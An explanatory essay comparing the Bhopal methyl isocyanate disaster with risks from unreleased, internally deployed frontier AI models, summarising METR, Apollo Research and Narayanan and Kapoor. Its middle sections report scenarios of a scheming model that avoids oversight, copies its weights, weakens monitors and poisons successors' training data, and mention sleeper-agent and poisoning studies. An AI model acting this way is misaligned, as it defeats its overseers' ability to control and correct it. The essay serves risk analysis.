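# Methyl isocyanate and unreleased AI models: hazards that never reach the consumer

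## Methyl isocyanate, the Bhopal leak and unreleased AI models

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a colourless, very toxic liquid that chemical companies use to make carbamates, a family of insecticides and weedkillers. The factory uses up the MIC in making carbamates, so it does not reach the farmers and gardeners who buy them. On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, a storage tank of MIC overheated at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and released gas over nearby houses, killing thousands of people.

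AI companies also have models that their customers never receive. A large model goes through months of training and testing, and often through use by the developer's own staff, before anyone outside the company can use it. Some models never become generally available. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model and its safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

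How closely the two cases resemble each other depends on some chemistry and on the way companies make models.

### An intermediate and its product

A chemical intermediate is a substance that a manufacturer makes in one step of a process and consumes in a later one, so that it is absent from the finished product. MIC is the intermediate for carbaryl, an insecticide that Union Carbide sold as Sevin. The Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of the company's own investigation, describes how the Indian plant made MIC. Workers there reacted carbon monoxide with chlorine to get phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War. They then combined the phosgene with methylamine, a close relative of ammonia, and heated the result until it split:

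COCl₂ (phosgene) + CH₃NH₂ (methylamine) → CH₃NHCOCl + HCl

CH₃NHCOCl → CH₃NCO (MIC) + HCl

In the last step MIC meets 1-naphthol, and the two join into one molecule with nothing left over:

CH₃NCO (MIC) + C₁₀H₇OH (1-naphthol) → C₁₀H₇OCONHCH₃ (carbaryl)

Every atom of the MIC ends up in the carbaryl, but the MIC itself no longer exists. Its reactive part, the N=C=O group, has become a stable link between the two halves of the new molecule. Chemists want MIC because that group bonds readily with other substances, but it also bonds with water and living tissue, which makes MIC dangerous outside the reactor.

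The quantities can be large. Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, which later passed to Bayer, at one point made 40 million pounds of MIC a year, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). That is about 50 tonnes a day. How much of it sits on the site is another matter. Engineers call the amount of a hazardous substance present at one moment the inventory, and the time it spends in the process or in storage before the next step consumes it the residence time. When a plant runs steadily,

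inventory = rate of production × residence time.

At 50 tonnes a day, MIC that waits a day for the next step means 50 tonnes on site. MIC that waits a minute means about 35 kilograms. Lowering the danger by removing or shrinking the hazard itself, instead of adding protective equipment around it, goes by the name of inherently safer design. (Chemists can also make carbaryl by a route that avoids MIC.)

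Intermediates do sometimes leave the factory, because companies trade them. Broughton (2005) recounts in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* that the Bhopal plant was at first approved only to mix pesticides from ready-made ingredients, including small quantities of MIC from its American parent company. It began making its own MIC later. Farmers received Sevin in both cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet *Methyl Isocyanate* (1992) lists few known exposures of the general public to MIC, though it mentions traces in cigarette smoke.

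### The toxicity of MIC and of carbaryl

MIC boils at 39°C and evaporates quickly well below that. Its vapour is about twice as heavy as air, so a cloud of it spreads along the ground. According to NOAA's *Methyl isocyanate*, a US government datasheet for emergency crews, the liquid reacts with water rather slowly below 20°C but violently when it is warmer, or when acids or alkalis are present. The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up and boils away more of the liquid. MIC molecules also link together, which releases heat too, and iron is one of the substances that can start this reaction. For these reasons, operators keep stored MIC between −10°C and 0°C, according to the National Research Council's 2012 study.

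Even a very small amount of the vapour is harmful. The National Research Council's *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Selected Airborne Chemicals* (2003) reviews the evidence, including a 1964 experiment in which four volunteers breathed MIC for one to five minutes. They noticed nothing at 0.4 parts per million (ppm), their eyes watered at 2 ppm, and they could not bear 21 ppm even for a moment. Toxicologists measure how deadly a gas is by its LC50, the concentration that kills half of a group of test animals over a set time. For rats breathing MIC for four hours, one laboratory found an LC50 of about 11 ppm, and others reported values from 5 to 17.5 ppm.

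People begin to smell MIC at about 2.1 ppm, roughly ten times the American guideline of 0.20 ppm for a life-threatening one-hour exposure, so smell is not a useful warning. Nobody knows what concentration kills a human being, and the guideline is deliberately cautious. It is based on mice that breathed 1 ppm for six hours a day late in pregnancy and whose pups survived nursing as well as other pups did. That exposure was converted to 6 ppm for one hour, on the assumption that harm depends on concentration multiplied by time, and then divided by a safety factor of 30.

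Carbaryl is much less toxic than MIC. According to EPA figures reproduced by the National Research Council, its oral LD50 in rats, the swallowed dose that kills half the animals, is 307 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which the EPA classes as moderately toxic. That dose can't be compared directly with a concentration in air, such as the 11 ppm for MIC, but the EPA also has an inhalation result for carbaryl. Its LC50 in rats is above 3.4 milligrams per litre of air, which puts it in the mildest category, "practically non-toxic". In the same units, 11 ppm of MIC is about 0.026 milligrams per litre. By inhalation, then, MIC is at least 130 times as deadly to rats as the pesticide made from it, if both tests ran for four hours. Even using the one-hour value for MIC, 45 ppm, the difference is more than thirtyfold. The ratio is rough because rats breathe carbaryl as a dust and MIC as a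 vapour, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference.

The Institute plant also used MIC to make aldicarb, a carbamate that is highly toxic whether a person swallows it, inhales it or gets it on the skin. The company had to bind it onto granules before farm workers could handle it safely. Manufacturers could thus use the same intermediate to make a garden insecticide and a serious poison, and a buyer could learn almost nothing about what was in the factory's tanks from toxicity tests on either product.

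In 1984 doctors could not have learned much about MIC from sources outside Union Carbide. The scientific literature then held a single published study of MIC in live animals, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* (Shusterman and Salmon, 2025). Union Carbide had more research but shared its reports only after the disaster. On the night of the leak, Bhopal's hospitals did not know which gas their patients had breathed or what it would do to them, as *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, reports.

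### The night of 2 to 3 December 1984

The Bhopal plant had stopped making MIC on 23 October, but on the night of the leak storage tank 610 still held 41 tonnes. Union Carbide's investigators later calculated from the residue that 450 to 900 kilograms of water had entered the tank. The route it took is still disputed. At 10.20 in the evening the pressure in the tank was 1.1 bar. At 11 it was 1.7 bar, still within the working range, and the operator, who had just come on shift, took it to be normal. By a quarter past midnight it had reached 3.1 bar, and it then rose past the top of the gauge. Staff heard rumbling from the tank and a screech from its safety valve. The temperature inside went above 200°C. The refrigeration plant, the scrubber that should have neutralised escaping gas and the flare that should have burned it were all out of service. For between one and two hours, vapour escaped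 through the valve and spread over the crowded settlements beside the plant, where most people were asleep. Accounts usually put the release at about 40 tonnes. The figure for MIC alone is probably lower, because the tank had held only 41 tonnes and some of that had reacted and stayed behind as residue. Outlook India's *Clouds Of Injustice*, a summary of an Amnesty International report, gives more than 35 tons of gases in all, at least 24 of them MIC. By 22 December the plant had turned the rest of its MIC stock into carbaryl.

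Most victims died of fluid in the lungs, the largest number one to three days after the leak. There is no agreed death toll. The Indian government gave the Supreme Court of India a figure of 5,295 in *Union of India v Union Carbide Corporation* (2023); the 1989 compensation settlement had assumed about 3,000. Broughton gives 3,800 immediate deaths, estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days, and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Amnesty International's *India* (2024) puts the total above 22,000, and the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster* puts it above 25,000. Much of the gap comes from how the deaths were counted. The official figure covers only death claims that the authorities accepted, just over 5,000 of some 15,000, and where a whole family died, nobody was left to file a claim. The higher totals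 include people who died years later and rest partly on extrapolation from health surveys. The official figure is best taken as a minimum. Sharma's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026), published for the forty-second anniversary, reported that some 150,000 people were still under treatment in December 2026.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most are language models. A language model is essentially a very large formula that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. The numbers in the formula are called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A trained model differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the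 model.

Making one begins with pretraining. Engineers start with random weights and show the model an enormous amount of text. For its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models of June 2026, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning data that a computer has generated. At each position in the text the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next, and it adjusts the weights to reduce the total error

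L = −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it).

The right token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model assigned it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model assigned it one in a hundred. Through small adjustments of this kind over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of practical reasoning, because all of these help to predict text.

A training run of this sort lasts weeks or months on many thousands of chips, some of which fail along the way. Engineers therefore save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they can resume after a fault or go back if training goes wrong. Each checkpoint is also a model that somebody can load and run. A company may end up with hundreds of checkpoints from a single project, most of which nobody outside the company will ever use.

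A freshly pretrained model continues text. When asked a question, it may reply with three more, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers make it more useful through further training, called post-training, a large part of which is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. An automatic grader, a person or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This training maximises the average score of the model's own output and doesn't require human text that shows the answer, so the model can learn methods that were not in its training data. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international scientific assessment of AI, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

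Safety training uses the same methods to teach different behaviour. For instance, the developer rewards the model for declining to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and for staying honest with its user. In practice companies mix this with the rest of post-training, so there is often no single day on which a capable model becomes safe. They can also make a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow requests but deliberately not trained to refuse dangerous ones. Testers want such versions because when a model refuses to plan an attack, they can't tell whether it could have planned one. When Anthropic tested whether its later model Mythos 5.1 could run propaganda campaigns on its own, it included a helpful-only version.

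Refusal training is one of several safeguards that a developer puts on a model, usually before release. Another is a filter, typically a second, smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers also monitor how people use the model and cut off those who abuse it. Written instructions placed ahead of every conversation help too; Anthropic found that they improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in Anthropic's own chat service. No single safeguard is reliable. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers now layer them across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

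Unlike refusal training, filters and monitoring don't change a model's weights, so a company can add or remove them without training anything. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, have the same underlying weights. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 was available at launch only to vetted partners who defend critical software. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 when its filters were not triggered. When they were, its scores fell to roughly those of the company's Opus 4.8.

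Before releasing a model, its developer tests it for dangerous abilities and for bad conduct, such as deceiving users or working around their instructions, and usually publishes the results in a system card. Staff can start using the model before these tests finish. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or do research. It may begin during training and continue for months with a version that has fewer safeguards than the public one. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with access to computers and files, now do much of this work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

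Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company. A developer can do this through an app, through a programming interface that other firms build on, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. With an app or an interface, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send in text and get text back. Release can also be partial. Mythos Preview went to a few partners but not to the public, so it counts as released only in a narrow sense.

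Diffusion, the social process by which the use of a technology spreads through people, firms and institutions, is slower and less tidy than release. For example, an accountant tries the model, a hospital signs a contract, or a ministry rewrites its rules to permit it. A model can be on sale around the world and have barely diffused. An unreleased model has no customers, but its weights are still on the company's servers and the company's staff may be using it every day. The question is whether something that no customer ever uses can be the main source of danger.

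## The argument that a model is dangerous before release

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that an AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before it goes on sale. The post criticizes the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and past work by outside testers including METR itself, for concentrating on tests before public release. Car makers similarly crash-test cars before selling them, and toy makers check for parts that a child could choke on. Such tests suit goods whose main danger is to the consumer, because a product that fails can be kept off the market before it hurts anyone.

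The same approach would suit AI if most of its risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption. METR accepts that testing before release prevents a good deal of harm, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. But it argues that a company already exposes the public to risk by possessing a powerful model or using it privately.

The idea predates METR's post. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, distinguished deployment risks, which come from using a model, from containment risks, which "arise from merely possessing a powerful AI model". It counted misuse by a company's own staff as a deployment risk. METR groups possession with private use, which makes the argument look more uniform than it is. Theft, the first of its three channels of harm, requires only a stored copy of the weights, while the other two, misuse by insiders and AI agents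 pursuing unintended goals, require a running model.

### Theft of the weights

For a theft to cause harm, the thief has to get past the company's security, copy the weights and find enough chips to run them. The model must also let the thief do something that models already on sale would not. METR adds that a thief may instead steal the company's algorithmic secrets and use them to build another model.

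AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, explains why an unreleased model would be worth stealing. Training a leading model cost close to a billion dollars and required chips that the United States tries to keep from its rivals. A country that stole a model only after its release would still be months behind, so to lead it would have to take the newest one from inside the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, adds that internal models probably include versions without guardrails and versions that the company has tuned to maximise dangerous abilities, which would have no safeguards for a thief to remove.

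Outsiders can't easily tell how well AI developers protect their internal models. The AI Frontiers commentary cites a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Neither case involved the theft of model weights. RAND, an American research institute, grades AI developers' security from level one, which stops hobby hackers, to level five, which should stop the most capable attackers in the world. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 model, released in 2025, was in line with level two. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney judged the industry's measures probably insufficient against attacks by states.

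Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) largely leave outside hackers out of their guide for AI companies, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one on sale, and possibly harder. Selling access through an app does not move the weights, so the danger of theft begins well before release and continues after it. The theft of an unreleased model is worse only while that model is more capable than what customers can already get, or has fewer safeguards.

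### Misuse by insiders

METR's second worry is that employees may misuse a model "for ideological or practical reasons". It also objects on principle that society as a whole probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems.

Delaney and colleagues analyze the risk in terms of means, motive and opportunity, all of which must be present for an insider to do harm. The means are whatever the model adds to what an employee could do with a public one, and this is likely to be greatest with a helpful-only version. Motive depends on whom the company hires and how it vets them, and opportunity depends on how many people have access and whether anybody checks what they do with it. An insider could use the model for a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon, copy the weights for somebody else, or tamper with the training of the next model.

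The time available for testing before release varies. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. A test at the end of such a period cannot prevent anything an employee has already done with the model.

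METR argues that secrecy makes the danger worse because people cannot prepare for an ability they have not heard of. Its example is an image generator without the usual restrictions, which can produce a convincing photograph of any scene. People are easier to fool if they don't know that such a model exists, because they have less reason to be suspicious of photographs. METR admits that secrecy also gives some protection against thieves. It describes no actual case of misuse by an insider, and the size of this risk depends heavily on how tightly a company controls access.

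### Agents with unintended goals

METR's third channel requires a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, but no thief or malicious employee. The model must be skilled enough to act on its own goals over many steps and have access to something that matters. METR suggests that such a model might sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. This could begin during training, before any employee has put the model to work.

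The biggest difference between an internal agent and a customer's is access. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models, and the employees who use them, can often reach the training systems, safety tests, security controls and model weights. A customer's agent normally can't reach any of these. *Companies' safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI*, a forum post, argues that a company's promise to notice dangerous abilities before external deployment does not cover a model that escapes while staff are using it.

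How far such an agent would get depends on how well it is monitored, and existing monitoring of internal agents has gaps. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) mention in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is evidence that a model could have opportunities to evade these systems, but it doesn't show whether a model would want to.

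### What a company can undo

In a footnote to its post, METR concludes that training a model is much less reversible than using or releasing it. If a company takes a model off its public interface, customers can no longer misuse it there, and if it stops using the model internally, the risks of internal use stop too. But a company that stops training still has the weights, and somebody may steal them as long as it keeps them.

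This is the purest form of the view that possession is dangerous, and it needs two qualifications. First, a company can delete the weights, a possibility METR does not discuss. A stored model is an irreversible hazard only once somebody else has a copy, and until then the company can end the risk by giving up a very expensive asset. Second, the ranking assumes release through an app or an interface. A company that publishes the weights for anyone to download can't take them back.

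Stopping internal use may also be less of a remedy than the footnote implies. It prevents new harm, but it does not undo what an agent has already done, such as hiding a flaw in the company's code or altering the data for the next model.

### Apollo's scenarios

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a much longer treatment, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It focuses on what happens when companies use their strongest systems to do AI research, rather than on theft or rogue employees. Stix and colleagues expect those systems to appear inside companies first, and some never to be released. AI researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company if used internally than if sold. Selling it would also let competitors use it. Internal models may have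 weaker safeguards than public ones, because safeguards often reduce capability and the company's reputation with customers is not at stake.

The first scenario is runaway progress. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that after a year developers can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. If efficiency starts at E₀ and grows by a factor k each year, then after t years it is

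E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ.

With k = 3, efficiency triples in a year. They then suppose that an AI system working as a researcher raises k to 9. To find how long the same tripling now takes, they solve

9ᵗ = 3, which gives t = ½.

A year's progress would take six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it doubles the rate, because 9 is 3 squared. Research three times as fast would give k = 27, and a year's progress would take four months.

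Either way, the calculation describes a single jump. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model would have to raise k again, and the company would have to replace its AI researchers as soon as a better version was ready. Stix and colleagues think this plausible and cite other people's models of it, but their own calculation doesn't show it. They fear that staff would have less time to test each model before putting it to work on the next, and that outsiders, who judge progress by the models on sale, might not notice that anything had changed.

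Their second scenario adds misalignment. A company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, and its developers give it more computing power and more freedom. It then meets obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its instructions. Getting around them helps it complete its task, so its training rewards it for doing so. Over many rounds of training, it develops a lasting tendency to gather resources, avoid oversight and protect its goal from interference. It behaves well when the developers are watching, because they would stop it if it openly defied them. Researchers call this covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals "scheming".

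The scheming model could then make hidden copies of itself, weaken the systems that monitor it and sabotage research that might expose it. Delaney and colleagues list ways it could also affect its successors, such as poisoning the synthetic data used to train the next model or corrupting the tests and automatic graders that shape that model's behaviour. By the time somebody discovers the problem, copies may be running throughout the company and its partners, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

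Parts of this have experimental support. The AI Frontiers commentary cites a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. These experiments show that a hidden fault can get into a model and survive testing, but because people did the tampering on purpose, they don't show whether a model would put one there on its own initiative. As evidence for that, Stix and colleagues could cite only what they called incompetent forms of scheming, which researchers had observed in controlled settings.

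In the third scenario the model follows orders, and the danger comes from the people who give them. Progress comes mostly from better software, so governments that watch for unusually large hardware purchases see none. The company's largely AI workforce lets it outcompete ordinary firms in almost any business it enters. Regulators can't keep up, and trade unions have little leverage over a company with few human workers.

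An executive and a few trusted researchers might then have unrestricted use of the newest system. They might set out to gain power, or begin harmlessly and come to seek it gradually. In the extreme case, they attempt a coup. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or reveal the plan. With AI, a small group could handle the planning, propaganda and hacking without those people's help, especially if the state had built AI into its armed forces. This scenario requires the rapid progress of the first one and several further steps, so it must be less likely than that progress alone.

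In 2025 Stix and colleagues wrote that full automation of AI research was not yet feasible. Companies have since moved some way towards it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimate Mythos Preview makes them four times as productive on average. Research may not progress four times as fast as a result, but the gain is a strong reason to use such a model internally, even if it is never sold.

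### Pathogens, reactors and pesticides

METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment. The AI Frontiers commentary makes the same comparison and notes that laboratories with dangerous pathogens get no "free pass" for having nothing to sell. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, another forum post, says that a car prototype on a company's own grounds can't run over a pedestrian in town, however defective it is, but that AI is more like a pathogen in a laboratory. One reader thought a test plane was a better comparison, because it eventually has to fly and can then damage its surroundings. The author replied that the pathogen also conveyed the idea of an irreparable breach.

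Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in American regulation. Anyone who wants to possess the Ebola virus, for any purpose, must first register with the Department of Health and Human Services. A manufacturer that wants to try a new chemical in a limited market must first satisfy the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must state how much it will make and how many people will be exposed. A company needs an EPA experimental use permit to test a new pesticide before registering it.

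The virus is the closest of these to the hidden-hazard view, because the duty to register comes with possession. The chemicals and pesticides are new products on their way to market, so their counterpart at Bhopal would be carbaryl before its approval, rather than the MIC in tank 610, which farmers were never going to receive. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between unreleased models and MIC itself. The closest is NDTV's opinion article *The Fragile Trust We Place In AI Safety*, which uses the Bhopal disaster to warn about neglected safety measures in AI generally.

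### The argument in premises

METR and Apollo stress different dangers, but the reasoning they share goes roughly as follows.

1. AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. (Empirical.)
2. Some of these models could do serious harm to outsiders if a thief, an employee or the model itself turned their abilities to that end. (Empirical.)
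3. With the security and oversight that companies actually have, at least one of these events is likely enough to matter. (Empirical.)
4. Theft, misuse by insiders and misaligned action can all happen without a release. (True from the description of each.)
5. Tests and safeguards that a company applies only at release cannot prevent harm that comes earlier. (A matter of timing.)
6. Companies ought to protect outsiders from serious risks to which they have not agreed. (Moral.)

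Conclusion: an unreleased model can seriously endanger the public, and companies ought to begin protecting the public before release.

There is good evidence that companies use models internally first, including the histories of GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. It is less certain that they will keep the best ones internal permanently. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and four expected public release. Some participants saw pressures to release, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting about new abilities. One thought that companies would keep their large models and sell cheaper ones derived from them.

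The claim that unreleased models could do serious harm has also become more plausible. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their internal models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources. But the employees feared release, so their concern is better evidence that the models are powerful than that keeping them inside the companies is dangerous.

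The argument leaves the most room for disagreement about likelihood. METR gives no probability for theft, misuse or misaligned action, and Apollo offers its scenarios as illustrations. A critic can accept that each of these events is possible and still think good locks, careful hiring and close monitoring make them rare.

The conclusion also does not imply that unreleased models are the main source of danger. METR calls testing before release necessary but insufficient, which could be true even if most harm came from customers. Stix and colleagues go further and suggest that the risks of internal deployment could exceed those of the systems companies had already released. Their suggestion depends on the further premise that the access and freedom a model has inside the company outweigh the far larger number of people who could use it outside.

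## The argument that harm comes from deployment

In April 2025, three months after METR's post, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that supports the opposite view. In it, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to change society profoundly over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

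Narayanan and Kapoor see both the benefits and the risks of AI "as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and they infer that the speed at which AI methods improve is not directly relevant to AI's effects on society. If they are right, an unreleased model should usually be a minor worry. They don't discuss internal models separately, so readers have to infer this from their account of how technologies spread and do harm.

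### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social effects into four stages, each subject to delays. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require firms to reorganise and laws or social norms to change.

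Inventors need chips and money, and they tend to work on the same popular ideas. An analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor rely least on the invention stage, and say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Innovators have to deal with the outside world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. Organisations also have much unwritten knowledge, and societies won't let AI developers experiment freely on patients or economies.

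Adoption requires people to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Diffusion takes even longer. Electricity didn't show up in productivity statistics until almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them.

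Progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

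### Capability and power

The other half of the essay concerns safety and depends on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. A model may be able to write a correct bank transfer but have no means of sending it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, generally doubt that anyone can stop such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment to keep it from using that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power.

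Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit, auditors test it periodically, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person will either start approving everything automatically or lose out to a less careful competitor.

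There is a good argument that merely possessing a model isn't dangerous. The methyl isocyanate at Bhopal could react in its tank once water got in, without anyone deciding to use it. A stored file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips, and even then the model can affect only what people have connected it to or what it can break into.

The distinction also makes the number of users less important, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw that conclusion. An agent with the passwords to a company's servers may have more power than a chatbot that answers questions for a hundred million people. By their standard, a model with a few thousand users could be more dangerous than one with millions.

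### Accidents, misuse and misalignment among a few thousand staff

Narayanan and Kapoor analyse several kinds of risk separately, mostly with products and their users in mind. Applying their analysis to a model that only a company's staff use is an inference.

"AI as Normal Technology" holds developers and deployers, the organisations that put a model to work, primarily responsible for preventing accidents. It argues that market forces often give these companies enough reason to be careful, and that regulation should fill the gaps. In self-driving cars, for example, Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies faced less pressure because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

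With an internal model, the developer and the deployer are the same company. It has strong reason to prevent an accident that would wipe its own servers, but less reason to prevent harm to outsiders, because the model has no customers who might leave and the victims may not know which model was responsible. In this respect internal use resembles social media more than self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend regulation when the harm from a company's carelessness can fall on others, so their account of accidents supports some oversight of internal use.

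They are sceptical that training a model to refuse requests can prevent misuse, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. A model can't tell whether a persuasive email is for an advertising campaign or a fraud. They therefore argue that the main defences should be downstream, where attackers strike. Examples are email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. These would work equally well against a customer, a thief or a rogue employee, and would make it less important that a company's internal versions lack safeguards.

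However, Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on defenders having powerful AI. A software company can use a good model to find the flaws in its own code before attackers do. If the best model is still inside an AI company, an employee who misuses it has an advantage no outside defender can match. On their view, the natural remedy would be to give defenders access sooner rather than lock the model up.

They also count the theft of a model's weights, the first of METR's channels, among the shocks society should prepare for, together with the publication of a powerful model's weights. They warn that a policy of keeping AI in a few hands leaves everybody exposed if the weights leak.

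Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. They expect organisations to trust AI in stages. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before they let it decide anything important. A deceptive model might behave well until it had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and say AI can also help to detect it.

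The argument from gradual trust is weaker inside an AI company. A hospital can try a model on appointment letters before using it to help with diagnosis. An AI company's everyday work is writing the code that trains and tests models, so even an agent's first tasks may involve important systems. The company can still restrict the agent's access, but it has to do so deliberately, and the restrictions slow down the work it wanted the agent to do.

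Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about "AI organizations" bears more directly on internal use. These are complex teams of agents that a developer controls and runs in parallel with ordinary organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor list building them among the practices they think make society less resilient, and they fear that such designs give AI more autonomy and resources. Apollo describes something very similar in its scenarios, where a company's workforce is largely AI.

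### Later writing on internal use and automated research

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They dropped the word "primarily" from the thesis and wrote that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They add that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system and a better design cannot remove them. In a footnote they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one.

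The guide also separates two arguments that readers often treat as one. The prediction of gradual economic change is based on the obstacles to diffusion. The case for safety is based mainly on the claim that people can control AI without first aligning it, which Narayanan and Kapoor say doesn't seem particularly hard. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other. Slow adoption of AI by accountants and hospitals is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a model in a developer's own data centre.

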